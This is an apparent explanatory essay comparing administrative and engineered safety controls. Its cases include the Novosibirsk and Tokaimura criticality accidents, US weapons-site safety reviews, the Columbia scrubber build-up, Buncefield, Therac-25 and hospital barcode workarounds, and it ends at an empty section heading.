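A plant in Novosibirsk made fuel rods from highly enriched uranium. Workers dipped the rods in chemical baths to smooth their surfaces, then pumped the used liquid to two tanks. Each tank was 3.5 metres high and 2 metres long, but by design only 100 millimetres thick, so neutrons could escape easily through its large sides.

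Because the tanks were supposed to be safe by their shape, nobody measured the uranium in the liquid, and the building had no equipment for doing so. A small amount of uranium came off the rods in each batch, and some of it settled at the bottom of the tanks and hardened into a crust. The plant inventoried its uranium every year but treated the whole building as one area, so it missed the small losses from each batch.

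The regulator had approved the tanks for uranium enriched to at most 36 per cent. This limit was an administrative control. Around 1986 the plant switched to 90 per cent without consulting the regulator, so nobody outside the plant checked whether the tanks were still safe.

In 1996 workers opened a smaller vessel upstream and found a 5.5-kilogram deposit that had been forming for more than ten years. They dissolved it, but nobody looked for similar deposits in the pipes or the flat tanks. The criticality limits for that equipment didn't require monitoring for accumulated uranium, so staff could follow them and still miss a deposit.

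The tanks had also bulged, probably over many years. At the widest points they were 132 millimetres thick instead of 100, and around the deposits they averaged 117. For a wide slab of thickness *t*, the ratio of the area of its two large faces to its volume is 2/*t*. An increase from 100 to 132 millimetres therefore leaves neutrons about 24 per cent less surface per unit of volume to escape through.

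On 15 May 1997 the criticality alarm sounded after a routine transfer. Workers pumped in a boron solution to absorb neutrons, but the tanks went critical five more times over the next 26 hours. They stopped the reaction by circulating a strong solution of lithium chloride. Nobody received a significant dose. The plant later recovered about 24 kilograms of uranium from the two tanks.

Passive controls are supposed to need little attention, but this one depended on the tanks keeping their shape, the enrichment of the uranium, and how much of it settled at the bottom. The plant began monitoring the deposits and the condition of the tanks only after the accident.

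### Tokaimura, September 1999

The accident at the JCO plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers. They were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent for the Joyo experimental reactor. The limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch, but the customer needed a uniform solution in lots of about 14.5 kilograms.

The licensing review concentrated on the equipment and did not examine the working procedure in detail, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999). *JCO Criticality Accident*, an article in the campaign group newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, reconstructs how the work changed from court records. According to the article, the plant was designed to make uranium powder and had no proper equipment for making the solution.

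| Date | Change in practice | Effect on criticality control |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Workers began dissolving the uranium in steel buckets instead of the approved vessel | Probably small, as long as each bucket held one batch |
| 1995 | Workers began mixing the solution in narrow storage columns, using an improvised pipe | The narrow shape could keep even several batches subcritical |
| September 1999 | Workers mixed seven batches in a wide precipitation tank | Neither the tank's shape nor the mass limit prevented criticality |

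The changes made the work easier. Using buckets saved about an hour. The drain on the storage columns was only 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it hard to fill bottles. The precipitation tank had a stirrer and was much easier to empty. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, the worker who survived gave another reason. The improvised pipe was illegal, so staff had to remove it whenever a government inspector visited, and the precipitation tank didn't need that pipe.

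This last explanation is hard to reconcile with the American regulator's review of the accident, which reported that the Japanese regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992 (NRC, 2000). The visits may have been informal tours, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The Japanese database entry *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission* dates the latest unauthorised change to the day before the accident.

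Managers had approved some of the earlier changes. JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions accepted a second operating procedure, but its safety division never reviewed it. Company spokesmen told the press that JCO hadn't submitted the procedure to the regulator because the company knew the regulator would not approve it. Using the precipitation tank violated even this unofficial procedure.

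The plant hadn't made this product for about three years, and JCO had recently laid off a third of its staff. Two of the three workers had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience with it. They normally handled uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, which had different safety limits. JCO had no specific requirement to train them in criticality safety, because both the company and the regulator believed that a criticality accident couldn't happen there.

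The workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September. The chain reaction began at about 10.35 the next morning, near the end of the seventh batch. The Nuclear Safety Commission put the total at about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that the same 45 litres would have been far from critical in the storage columns.

The reaction continued for nearly 20 hours. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into it, and teams of workers had to drain the jacket to stop the reaction. The two men who had been pouring the solution died 82 and 210 days after the accident.

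More than one change contributed to the accident. The 1995 change used equipment for a purpose it wasn't meant for, but the narrow vessel still provided protection. By 1999, workers were used to mixing the solution in equipment meant for something else, and using a different container may have seemed like a small step. A criticality specialist would have seen that changing the container removed the most important control.

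### Was equipment failure really minor?

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that equipment failure was at most a minor factor in each of the 22 accidents. This is clearly true of the Siberian accident, and the NRC found that no hardware failure contributed at Tokaimura. The other two cases are harder to reconcile with their conclusion.

At Idaho, the leaking valve started the dilution, and the accident wouldn't have happened without it. A working density alarm would probably have given enough warning to prevent the accident. Both equipment failures therefore mattered. Calling them "minor" makes sense only if the main cause was that managers let equipment stay broken, which is a reasonable judgement about responsibility.

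At Novosibirsk, the bulging tanks reduced the safety margin, and McLaughlin and colleagues describe the accident as perhaps a combination of complacency and vessel failure. How much the bulge mattered is uncertain. Design calculations had put the smallest critical amount at more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, while the tanks held about 17. But the calculations may not have allowed for a dense crust at the bottom, so the bulge may not explain the whole difference.

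The report also makes the more limited claim that equipment failure alone caused none of the accidents. This fits all four cases, but it is less informative than it sounds, because an investigator who looks for a human mistake will nearly always find one. Every accident in the report had several causes, and when several controls have to fail, people usually have a chance to notice the first failure.

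The classification also affects what a plant should do next. If Idaho's managers had treated the accident as a failure to follow procedures, they might have settled for more training. They increased training but also installed redundant sensors and automatic safety controls, which would have made the plant less dependent on a worker remembering to take a sample.

### The missing denominator

Rules may be much less reliable than hardware, but a collection of accidents like this one can't establish that.

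Before Russia's first criticality accident, nearly all the process vessels in its plants were wide, because wide vessels allowed higher production. They were safe only if workers controlled what went into them. When a plant relies on rules, every accident there involves rules that failed or were inadequate, so counting its accidents makes rules look bad, however reliable they are.

Suppose that an industry has 95 wide tanks protected by rules and five narrow tanks protected by their shape. If a wide tank and a narrow one are equally likely to have an accident, 95 per cent of accidents will still happen in wide tanks. Even if each narrow tank were ten times as dangerous, wide tanks would account for about two-thirds:

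95 ÷ (95 + 5 × 10) = 0.66.

Comparing the two kinds of control would require knowing how many tanks of each kind there were, how long plants used them and how often something challenged their controls. McLaughlin and colleagues don't give these figures for the industry, but they report that workers at Novosibirsk transferred liquid into and out of the flat tanks up to 300 times a year, or perhaps 3,900 times in the 13 years before the accident. Nobody counted how often workers at Tokaimura mixed solution safely in the storage columns, or how often a sample at Idaho revealed a weak solution in time.

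Accident reports also overrepresent failed controls. When sampling catches a problem, the accident doesn't happen, so the case never enters the collection. Someone who reads only about accidents will see only the cases where sampling failed, even if it works 99 times out of 100.

A comparison over time avoids part of this problem. Russia had 11 of these accidents from 1953 to 1968, while it was replacing its wide vessels, and only two in the next 31 years. This decline is consistent with safer shapes preventing accidents. But over the same period, plants also hired criticality specialists, measured critical masses more thoroughly and wrote better standards, and managers paid more attention to the hazard, so the decline can't be credited to the vessels alone.

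Three of the later accidents happened where protection by shape ended and the plant relied on people to control the amount or concentration of fissile material. At Idaho, uranium accumulated in the wide section at the bottom of a narrow column. The Siberian container controlled the neutrons passing between containers but not the number of ingots inside. At Tokaimura, the wide tank was available as an alternative to the narrow columns. This pattern is consistent with rules being weaker, but the selection problem would also produce it. Novosibirsk is the exception, because the vessel that went critical there was supposed to be safe by its shape.

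The four accidents are much better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail. One case is enough to show that two alarms and a sampling rule can all be missing while the safety analysis still includes them. Estimating how many other plants have the same problem requires evidence from plants that haven't had an accident.

### Accidents since 2000

The published count of process accidents was still 22 in October 2020, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper by the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division (NCSD). The paper lists Tokaimura as the last such accident reported anywhere.

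Five accidents occurred in the 30 years from 1970 to 1999, or one every six years. If that rate had continued, the chance of 21 years without an accident would have been about 3 per cent (*e*⁻³·⁵). The risk therefore probably fell, though it may have fallen partly because plants processed less uranium and plutonium.

The calculation also assumes that countries report their accidents. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos review described only eight of the 20 process accidents that had happened by then. The other 12 were all in the Soviet Union and didn't appear in the review until the next edition, in 2000.

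## Eroded criticality controls found before an accident

Inspectors sometimes find failed controls at plants that haven't had an accident. Their reports help with the selection problem in accident records, because inspectors see working controls as well as failed ones. Two surveys of American weapons sites, 24 years apart, describe how widespread the weaknesses were, and two individual cases show how long people can miss them.

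### Too many written rules

After the Tokaimura accident in 1999, the US Department of Energy sent a team to look for similar weaknesses at five of its sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2001), an independent federal agency that reviews safety at the department's weapons sites, separately sent staff to four: Savannah River, Y-12, Rocky Flats and Hanford. Neither team found an imminent danger, but the Board's report, TECH-29, criticised an "overreliance on administrative controls" at all four.

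Savannah River was the worst, partly because its equipment was old and partly because of its method of analysis. Analysts there tried to list every way a criticality could happen with a probability above one in a million a year, and then assigned two controls to each. This required so many controls that many ended up as procedures, and the two controls for a given accident often weren't independent. Under one procedure, workers judged by eye whether a liquid sample contained solids. The site also stored large volumes of enriched uranium solution, and the reviewers warned that relying so heavily on rules there "may eventually pose a real criticality problem".

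The sites also reported broken rules differently. Savannah River reported even minor breaches of cautious working limits, which produced so many reports that supervisors might stop noticing the serious ones. Y-12 reported no criticality occurrences to the department between February 1998 and January 2000, but its own records for that period list 287 criticality "deficiencies". Anyone comparing the sites by their official reports could have concluded that Y-12 had the fewest problems.

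Rocky Flats and Hanford differed mainly in how they maintained hardware. Rocky Flats formally maintained only a few key systems, such as the criticality alarm, while Hanford formally maintained all the criticality equipment in its newer processes. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also found that contractors often avoided neutron absorbers because the standards required regular checks on them. This requirement was sensible, but it gave plants a reason to choose a weaker control.

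The Board asked the department for a plan within 60 days. The department's own team had already found many of the same problems, and its field offices had begun assigning more people to criticality oversight. Savannah River's contractor was changing its method of analysis. In 2002, the Board followed TECH-29 with a formal recommendation on administrative controls.

### Staff turnover

In March 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote to the Energy Secretary about Y-12, Savannah River and Los Alamos. The accompanying staff report, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025), again found no imminent danger and again described a heavy reliance on administrative controls. Written safety evaluations had improved, especially those that followed a standard the Department of Energy revised in 2017. The new concern was that experienced people kept leaving.

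| Site | Workers with over five years in the job | Supervisors with over five years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, plutonium facility | 11% | 9% |
| Savannah River, L-Area | 24% | 0% |
| Y-12, enriched uranium operations | 45% | 8% |

These figures measure only the time since someone qualified for their current job, so a supervisor with 20 years at another plant could count as new. They still suggest that sites struggled to keep supervisors. Workers told the reviewers that promotion meant losing union status and that the extra responsibility wasn't worth it. Many senior workers had stayed for a pension that new employees no longer get.

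Y-12 also lost 26 criticality engineers in two and a half years. It hired 41, which kept the number of qualified engineers at about 30, but 14 of those had less than five years' experience. Experienced staff complained that newcomers left as soon as they were trained.

Turnover can weaken a rule even if everyone still follows it. In several cases, engineers couldn't explain the basis of a safety evaluation because its writers had left. The contractors eventually showed there was no safety problem. But someone who doesn't know why a limit exists will find it harder to recognise a change in the process that makes the limit unsafe.

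Annual reviews should catch such changes. The American standard requires plants to check at least once a year that workers follow procedures and that the process still matches its evaluation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that some of these reviews lasted 15 minutes and others more than an hour. Many resembled an oral exam, which tests whether workers know the rules rather than whether they follow them. Y-12 required its reviewers to watch the work. Reviewers also covered only some activities each year, and problems had persisted for several years in activities they had not selected.

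Turnover was high, but the evidence that it caused lapses is weaker. The federal office overseeing Y-12 had seen performance decline in several areas and thought inexperience and overwork could explain it. But the Board's staff didn't compare the error rates of new and experienced crews, and none of the three sites regularly analysed its own violations for trends. Savannah River had kept its number of criticality engineers stable, but its criticality committees had still stopped meeting regularly. Turnover is a plausible cause of erosion, though probably not the only one.

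The 2025 letter set no deadline for a reply and left further discussion to the department's annual criticality briefing. By then the department was already running criticality workshops, its field offices were following up on the contractors' corrective actions, and Y-12 had hired an experienced engineer mainly to train new engineers.

### The scrubber at Columbia

Westinghouse's fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina, turns uranium hexafluoride gas into reactor fuel. One of its scrubbers, S-1030, cleans exhaust air from several processes. The air enters through a wide inlet section and passes through plastic packing, where sprayed water catches gases and particles.

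The scrubber was too wide for its shape to prevent a chain reaction, and it was always wet, so its safety depended on limiting the mass of uranium inside. From June 2009 the limits were 29 kilograms in the inlet section and about 21 in the packing, the smallest amounts that could go critical under ideal conditions.

In its safety analysis, Westinghouse assumed that very little uranium would reach the scrubber and that the spray would dissolve or wash away any that did. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) reconstructed the case and found that the company had considered a sudden arrival of uranium but never a gradual build-up. Four kinds of check should have revealed such a build-up.

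| Check | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| Monthly samples of the scrubber water | Most of the deposit didn't dissolve, so it didn't show up in the water |
| Visual inspections of the ducts | Workers had to remove anything beyond a light dusting, but their procedures told them to notify criticality staff only above 19 kilograms |
| Gamma-ray surveys of the ducts | Results depended on who did the survey, couldn't measure the amount, and never reached the level that required action |
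| Annual inspection of the scrubber | Staff found deposits but assumed that they contained little uranium |

Workers often recorded what they saw. In August 2014 they noted a green puddle an inch and a half deep in the inlet duct, and in March 2015, 64 kilograms of material in the ducts leading to the scrubber. Nobody told the criticality staff how much material there was, and managers didn't track the records. A company audit in 2014 checked whether staff had copied the ventilation controls correctly from the safety analysis into the procedures, but not whether anyone was carrying them out.

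The plant's own cleaning procedure, revised in April 2015, gave the correct uranium concentration for the trapped powder, usually 45 to 48 per cent.

In late April 2016, two workers were pressure-washing the inlet when a slab of about 20 kilograms fell from the top. An engineer told them to keep washing, saying the slab would dissolve, but it still hadn't two weeks later.

At the annual clean-out, which began in late May, workers removed 197 kilograms of green sludge and solid chunks from the inlet section. The first laboratory results, received on 30 May, showed that the material was 41 to 62 per cent uranium. The next day a criticality engineer concluded that the deposit did not exceed the limit, but he counted only what was still in the scrubber, not what workers had already removed. The plant had all the results by 2 June and restarted the scrubber that day.

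Many staff distrusted the results because they were sure the material was mostly fluoride. They looked for a better way to measure it, and the new method later gave 47 per cent, in line with the first tests. Meanwhile, the plant's uranium accounting department learned the concentration on 1 June and arranged to add the material to its inventory.

The scrubber's inlet held about 87 kilograms of uranium, three times its limit. Senior managers learned of the problem on 13 July and shut the scrubber down the next day. They restarted it on 20 July without checking the packing directly behind the inlet, then stopped it again eight days later. Workers found another 255 kilograms of material in the packing and the body of the scrubber, enough to exceed the packing limit too.

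### How close Columbia came, and for how long

Westinghouse (2016) said that the event had caused no injuries and no "actual safety consequences". It calculated *k* at about 0.89 and estimated that the scrubber would need another 310 kilograms of uranium to exceed the licence limit of 0.98. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed. The company had assumed an enrichment of 4.1 per cent, below the plant's usual 4.4, and the chemical make-up of the deposit was uncertain. The inspectors calculated that there was enough uranium for a chain reaction if someone had heaped it into a compact mound.

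The company had calculated *k* for the deposit as workers found it, in a long, shallow trough. The inspectors thought it had ended up there "by luck and not by design", and they also asked what would happen if it changed shape. Their question matters more for safety, because workers had been moving the material with pressure hoses without knowing how much uranium it contained.

The routine clean-out uncovered the build-up, but the plant took about six weeks to recognise what it had found. In 2006 workers had already removed 23 kilograms of uranium from the packing and found well over 29 kilograms in the inlet. A clean-out in May 2009 also produced uranium-rich material, which was within the 1,956-kilogram limit then in force. A month later the plant cut the limit to 29 kilograms but still assumed that little uranium would collect. Westinghouse's investigation concluded that the unsatisfactory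 conditions had lasted since 2009.

Cleaning once a year may never have been enough. In the six weeks after the May clean-out, the inlet collected about 5 kilograms of uranium. At that rate it would reach 29 kilograms in

29 ÷ 5.06 × 6 ≈ 34 weeks.

This is only one measurement, and the inspectors thought the long-term rate was impossible to determine. Changes to the plant may also have increased the rate. Westinghouse had removed filters from some ovens in 2005 and stopped continuously draining the spray water in 2009, without working out how either change would affect the scrubber.

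The inspectors concluded that the controls hadn't made a criticality "highly unlikely" and that nothing else in the scrubber would have prevented one. They also criticised managers for not enforcing procedures. Westinghouse reported the event to the regulator on 14 July, although the inspectors said it had known enough by 2 June to be required to report it within an hour.

Before the scrubber restarted in October, a second team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) reviewed the new controls. As an engineered control, Westinghouse had sized and placed the drains to keep the liquid shallow enough to be safe. Most of the other controls still depended on people. For example, staff had to inspect the inlet every week and clean out the packing every six weeks, and they now had to measure the uranium at each clean-out. These controls are better because they test the old assumption, but they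 will protect the scrubber only while staff keep carrying them out. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the regulator later made Westinghouse's commitments binding in an order and, in return, imposed no fine.

### Los Alamos since 2011

On 11 August 2011, a technician at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico placed eight plutonium rods close together in a glovebox to photograph them for senior managers. The blog Chemjobber (2017) quotes this account from an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation.

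The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* says the rods "nearly caused a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Placing the rods so close together reduced the safety margin, but only a calculation of *k* for that arrangement could show how much remained. The Center also reports that key engineers who had already urged the laboratory to take better precautions left after the incident.

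The weaknesses existed before the photograph was taken. In an article carried by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Douglas Bowen, who worked on the laboratory's criticality staff around 2007, said of that period, "We couldn't prove we were safe."

Inspections and internal checks found more problems over the next two years. In December 2012 the laboratory discovered that its safety evaluations for two vault rooms hadn't properly considered how material in one storage location affected material in another, according to *Excellence Unfulfilled at the LANL's Plutonium Facility* (2013), a digest of the Board's weekly reports by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Workers could have followed every rule in those rooms without knowing whether the rules were adequate. Two months later the laboratory started an intensive course for new criticality staff.

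After a review of Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2013, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) reported significant departures from federal requirements and industry standards. Some were "long standing", which the Board took as a sign that federal oversight was also flawed. The laboratory had recorded 16 criticality violations in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013, according to a trade article republished by the Los Alamos Study Group. The higher rate in 2013 could reflect worsening controls or closer scrutiny.

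The laboratory's director paused work in the plutonium facility on 27 June 2013. NNSA's *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause* (2013), a status paper from the federal agency that runs the weapons laboratories, calls the pause temporary. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reports that the testing of old weapon cores and the making of new ones stopped for roughly four years. An internal estimate put the lost productivity from idling the facility at more than a million dollars a day.

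In 2017 the laboratory had 10 fully qualified criticality engineers and needed 27, according to the Center's investigation, as excerpted on Chemjobber. That August, a casting crew put too much material in one place, and workers didn't notice until they moved it three days later, according to the Associated Press' *Oversight panel* (2017).

Staffing later improved, but the number of qualified engineers, not counting subcontractors, then dropped from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022, according to the Board's 2025 review. Los Alamos asked a group of Energy Department experts for help in January 2023. They found that the laboratory still hadn't resolved several problems that its own criticality committee had reported for the 2022 financial year.

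The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also found signs of progress. Los Alamos had built a training centre where workers could practise glovebox work. The laboratory had also asked workers to help rewrite a procedure for moving material after it was repeatedly violated.

By then, some of the laboratory's work with plutonium in liquids had been on hold for more than a decade. If it resumes, many of the workers may be new to it, as were two of the three workers in the Tokaimura accident.

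## How engineered controls fail, and what differs

Hardware can also fail without anyone noticing. An interlock may go years without being triggered, and a shut-off valve that has seized open looks much like one that would still close. Engineers call this an unrevealed failure, because nobody learns of it until someone tests the device or an emergency requires it to work.

Staff notice some faults at once because production stops, as when a bad sensor shuts a process down for no reason. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls these "safe" failures. "Dangerous" failures can stop the device from working when needed. Unless the equipment can diagnose itself, the chance that one has happened grows until the next test.

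### The proof-test formula

A proof test is a periodic test that shows whether a safety device would still work. Suppose that a device develops dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per year, and that every test finds any fault and leads to a quick repair. The chance that the device is broken *t* years after its last test is

1 − exp(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*,

provided that λ*t* is small. If the plant tests every *T* years, this chance is zero just after a test and about λ*T* just before the next one. The average is halfway between:

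average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2.

A demand is an occasion when the device has to work. The formula suits devices that face no more than about one demand a year, because testing is meant to reveal a fault before a real emergency occurs.

A device that fails dangerously about once in 50 years has a failure rate of 0.02 a year. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, which matches the NRC's basic credit for an active device. If the plant skips the tests for five years, the average rises to 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.05. By the end of the fifth year the probability is nearly 0.1, and the device should get no more credit than one trained worker.

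*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives a similar example. Testing every two years instead of every year doubles the average from 0.007 to 0.014, which moves the device into a lower safety grade although nobody has changed the equipment.

The test is therefore an administrative control. Someone has to schedule it, find a time when the process can stop, follow the procedure, repair any fault and record the result. Part of the protection credited to the hardware depends on people continuing to do this work.

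Tests can also miss faults. HSE points out that some devices can't survive a full test (a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for example), and that testing others would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year at a plant that shuts down every four years. Tested only at shutdowns, the valve has an average failure probability of 0.032. Staff could also move it part of the way every three months without stopping the plant. This would catch faults that account for 0.009 failures a year, but the other 0.007 would have to wait for the shutdown:

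(0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.007 × 4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015.

Even hourly partial tests would leave the probability at 0.014. The failure rates are invented for illustration, but any partial test leaves a minimum probability that more frequent testing can't reduce.

Mistakes by the people doing the test also limit how far testing can reduce the average probability of failure. Suppose technicians leave a device disabled after 1 test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.01 to the average, as much as all the hardware faults in the yearly example. Monthly testing would cut the hardware part to about 0.0008 but wouldn't reduce the 0.01.

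### Buncefield, December 2005

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the fuel level on a control-room screen and triggered alarms at three levels as the tank filled. If the fuel rose above all three, an independent switch would sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, a report by the two British regulators responsible for major hazards (together called the Competent Authority), explains how both protections failed on the same night.

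The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. on 11 December while petrol was still flowing into the tank. All three alarms used its reading, so none sounded. The switch didn't work either, and at 5.37 a.m. petrol began spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

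The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of the tank and letting it settle again, and they didn't always log the fault. According to Howard in *The Buncefield Incident*, the contractor's engineers came out four times. They noted that the gauge needed new bearings, but nobody fitted them.

A less obvious problem with the Buncefield switch was that testing could disable it. To test it, a technician raised a small lever, which set off the alarm. Afterwards a padlock had to hold the lever horizontal, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped any lower. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. The switch could therefore pass its test and stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever. The proof-test formula doesn't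 account for this, because it assumes that a test leaves the device in working order.

Two independent engineered controls earn the highest score on the NRC's simple scale, but these two were less independent than they looked. The same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The Competent Authority also found that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was faulty, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often out of action. Managers never considered the two problems together. They had also tolerated missing switches before. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. A busy tank nearby had operated without a switch for at least nine months.

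Later versions of the gauging system could have revealed the stuck gauge by raising an alarm when the level reading stayed flat while fuel was arriving, but the depot hadn't upgraded. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or send a much stronger beam through a foil to produce X-rays. Safety depended on matching the beam's strength to the equipment in its path.

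*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals had installed only 11 Therac-25 machines, according to lecture slides by Dror Feitelson. He attributes the overdoses to race conditions (software faults that depend on the timing of events) in how the program read what the worker typed.

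Models before the Therac-25 had used software mainly for convenience. The Therac-25's designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and relied almost entirely on software to keep the machine safe, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. Yet the first safety analysis left out the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

Accident records usually lack a comparison case, but the older Therac-20 provides one for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that it contained the same software error that was involved in the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The two models differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the mechanism is clear, and the case supports keeping a physical barrier as a backup to software.

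The proof-test formula doesn't cover this kind of failure, because software doesn't wear out. The error was there from the start, and a test would reveal it only by reproducing the right conditions. The manufacturer fixed individual errors as people found them, but the machine remained unsafe. In 1987 the manufacturer announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner valued this circuit because it would protect against a wide range of faults, including ones nobody had found.

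Leveson acknowledges in *Medical Devices* that information about how the manufacturer developed the Therac-25 software is incomplete because no official body ever investigated the accidents. About thirty years after the accidents, she wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Bar codes on the door frame

Hospital bar-code systems are engineered controls that depend heavily on people. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns her if they don't match the prescription. She can override the warning, or give the medicine without scanning, if she records a reason.

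For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how its system could fail. They also examined a month of override records from four hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

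| | Medicines | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Administrations analysed | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| Overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 (10.3%) | 6,035 (4.2%) |
| Most common reason | Code wouldn't scan, cause unspecified (24,620) | No readable wristband code (3,631) |

An override isn't necessarily an error, and many were unavoidable. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some medicines arrived without a code. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan covered the bar code. But for more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the only recorded reason was that the code wouldn't scan, so the records don't show whether the equipment was broken or the nurse was in a hurry.

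The most worrying workarounds didn't require an override. Nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband codes and stuck them on carts and door frames, or wore them on their belts. When a nurse scans a copy, the computer registers that she is with the right patient, even if she is standing in the corridor. The record then looks like full compliance, as a second signature does after a hurried double check.

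Koppel and colleagues set out to identify workarounds, so their list doesn't show how common each one was. The equipment they studied is also old, but the problem has continued. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a later Norwegian study in which observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw departures from the bar-code policy in more than half of their observations.

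### Testing hardware and testing people

A valve closes the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so plants can measure how often their hardware fails. Companies on the Norwegian continental shelf report their test results to the offshore regulator, Havtil, which publishes them beside the industry's own targets (Havtil, 2026).

| Device | Tests failed in 2025 | Target | Installations that missed the target |
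|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Pressure safety valves | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Deluge valves, which release water onto a fire | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Blowdown valves, which release gas pressure | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Shutdown valves on pipes from the seabed | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |

If faults build up evenly between tests, a valve that fails 1.6 per cent of its tests is out of action about 0.8 per cent of the time. The companies run the tests themselves, so the figures may understate the failure rate, but few industries have comparable data on their written rules. Researchers can plant errors for nurses to find, but people recognise tests and behave differently, and one crew's result doesn't reliably predict the next crew's.

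The Norwegian figures also show how much hardware depends on upkeep. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025. The safety-critical part of the backlog fell somewhat, but several installations still missed their own schedules for safety-critical maintenance. More than 40 per cent of the workers who answered Havtil's survey thought inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

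### How failures spread

Workers can pick up a shortcut from one another, as in the uranium sampling example, but a worn valve doesn't make the next valve wear faster. Hardware failures spread instead through shared designs and shared maintenance. A fault in a program or a switch may be in every unit on delivery, so buying two identical devices gives little protection against it. Two models of the Therac had the same error because software was reused.

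Engineered controls are also easier to correct. Changing a design corrects every unit built afterwards, whereas retraining has to reach each worker and be repeated as people leave. However, someone still has to find and modify the units already in service.

### Whether a bypass leaves a trace

Deciding not to look at a dial usually leaves no evidence, whereas disabling a device often leaves some, such as a missing padlock, a disconnected wire or an entry in a computer log. Somebody still has to record that evidence and look for it.

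BSEE (2025), the American offshore safety regulator, inspected bypassed safety devices on five production platforms run by five companies. Several companies had policies for tagging and tracking bypasses, but their staff weren't documenting the bypasses properly. At several sites, the software that should have stored a history of alarms and control actions wasn't working. Companies also had procedures requiring audits of bypasses but gave the inspectors none.

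Staff often used a "maintenance bypass", which disables every function of a sensor. During start-up, they might need to switch off only the low-pressure trip, but this bypass also removed protection against high pressure. Some devices stayed bypassed for long periods because waves and weather kept setting them off. Five platforms are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but they show that a bypass can go unrecorded, just as a broken rule can, if nobody keeps the log.

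### When a person is the better control

Devices respond only to what their designers chose to measure. At Buncefield, the gauge was stuck and the switch was disabled, but members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the vapour and alerted staff. Hospital users, rather than the manufacturer, found the Therac-25's problems and pressed for a solution.

People can also recognise when a control is wrong. In one example from Koppel and colleagues, the pharmacy sends two 20-milligram tablets, but the scanner accepts only the code for one 40-milligram tablet. A nurse can see that the dose is the same. In an emergency, she may also need to give a medicine before its order reaches the computer. The override makes the control weaker against mistakes, but removing it could harm patients by delaying urgent treatment.

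Relying on a person is therefore reasonable when situations vary a great deal, the danger is visible and there is time to act. Filling a uranium tank meets none of these conditions, because the task is repetitive, workers cannot see *k* rising, and a chain reaction may begin before they can respond. At Buncefield people did notice the danger, but only after the petrol had escaped. This supports having people watch for the unexpected while keeping the switch.

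### What it costs to change

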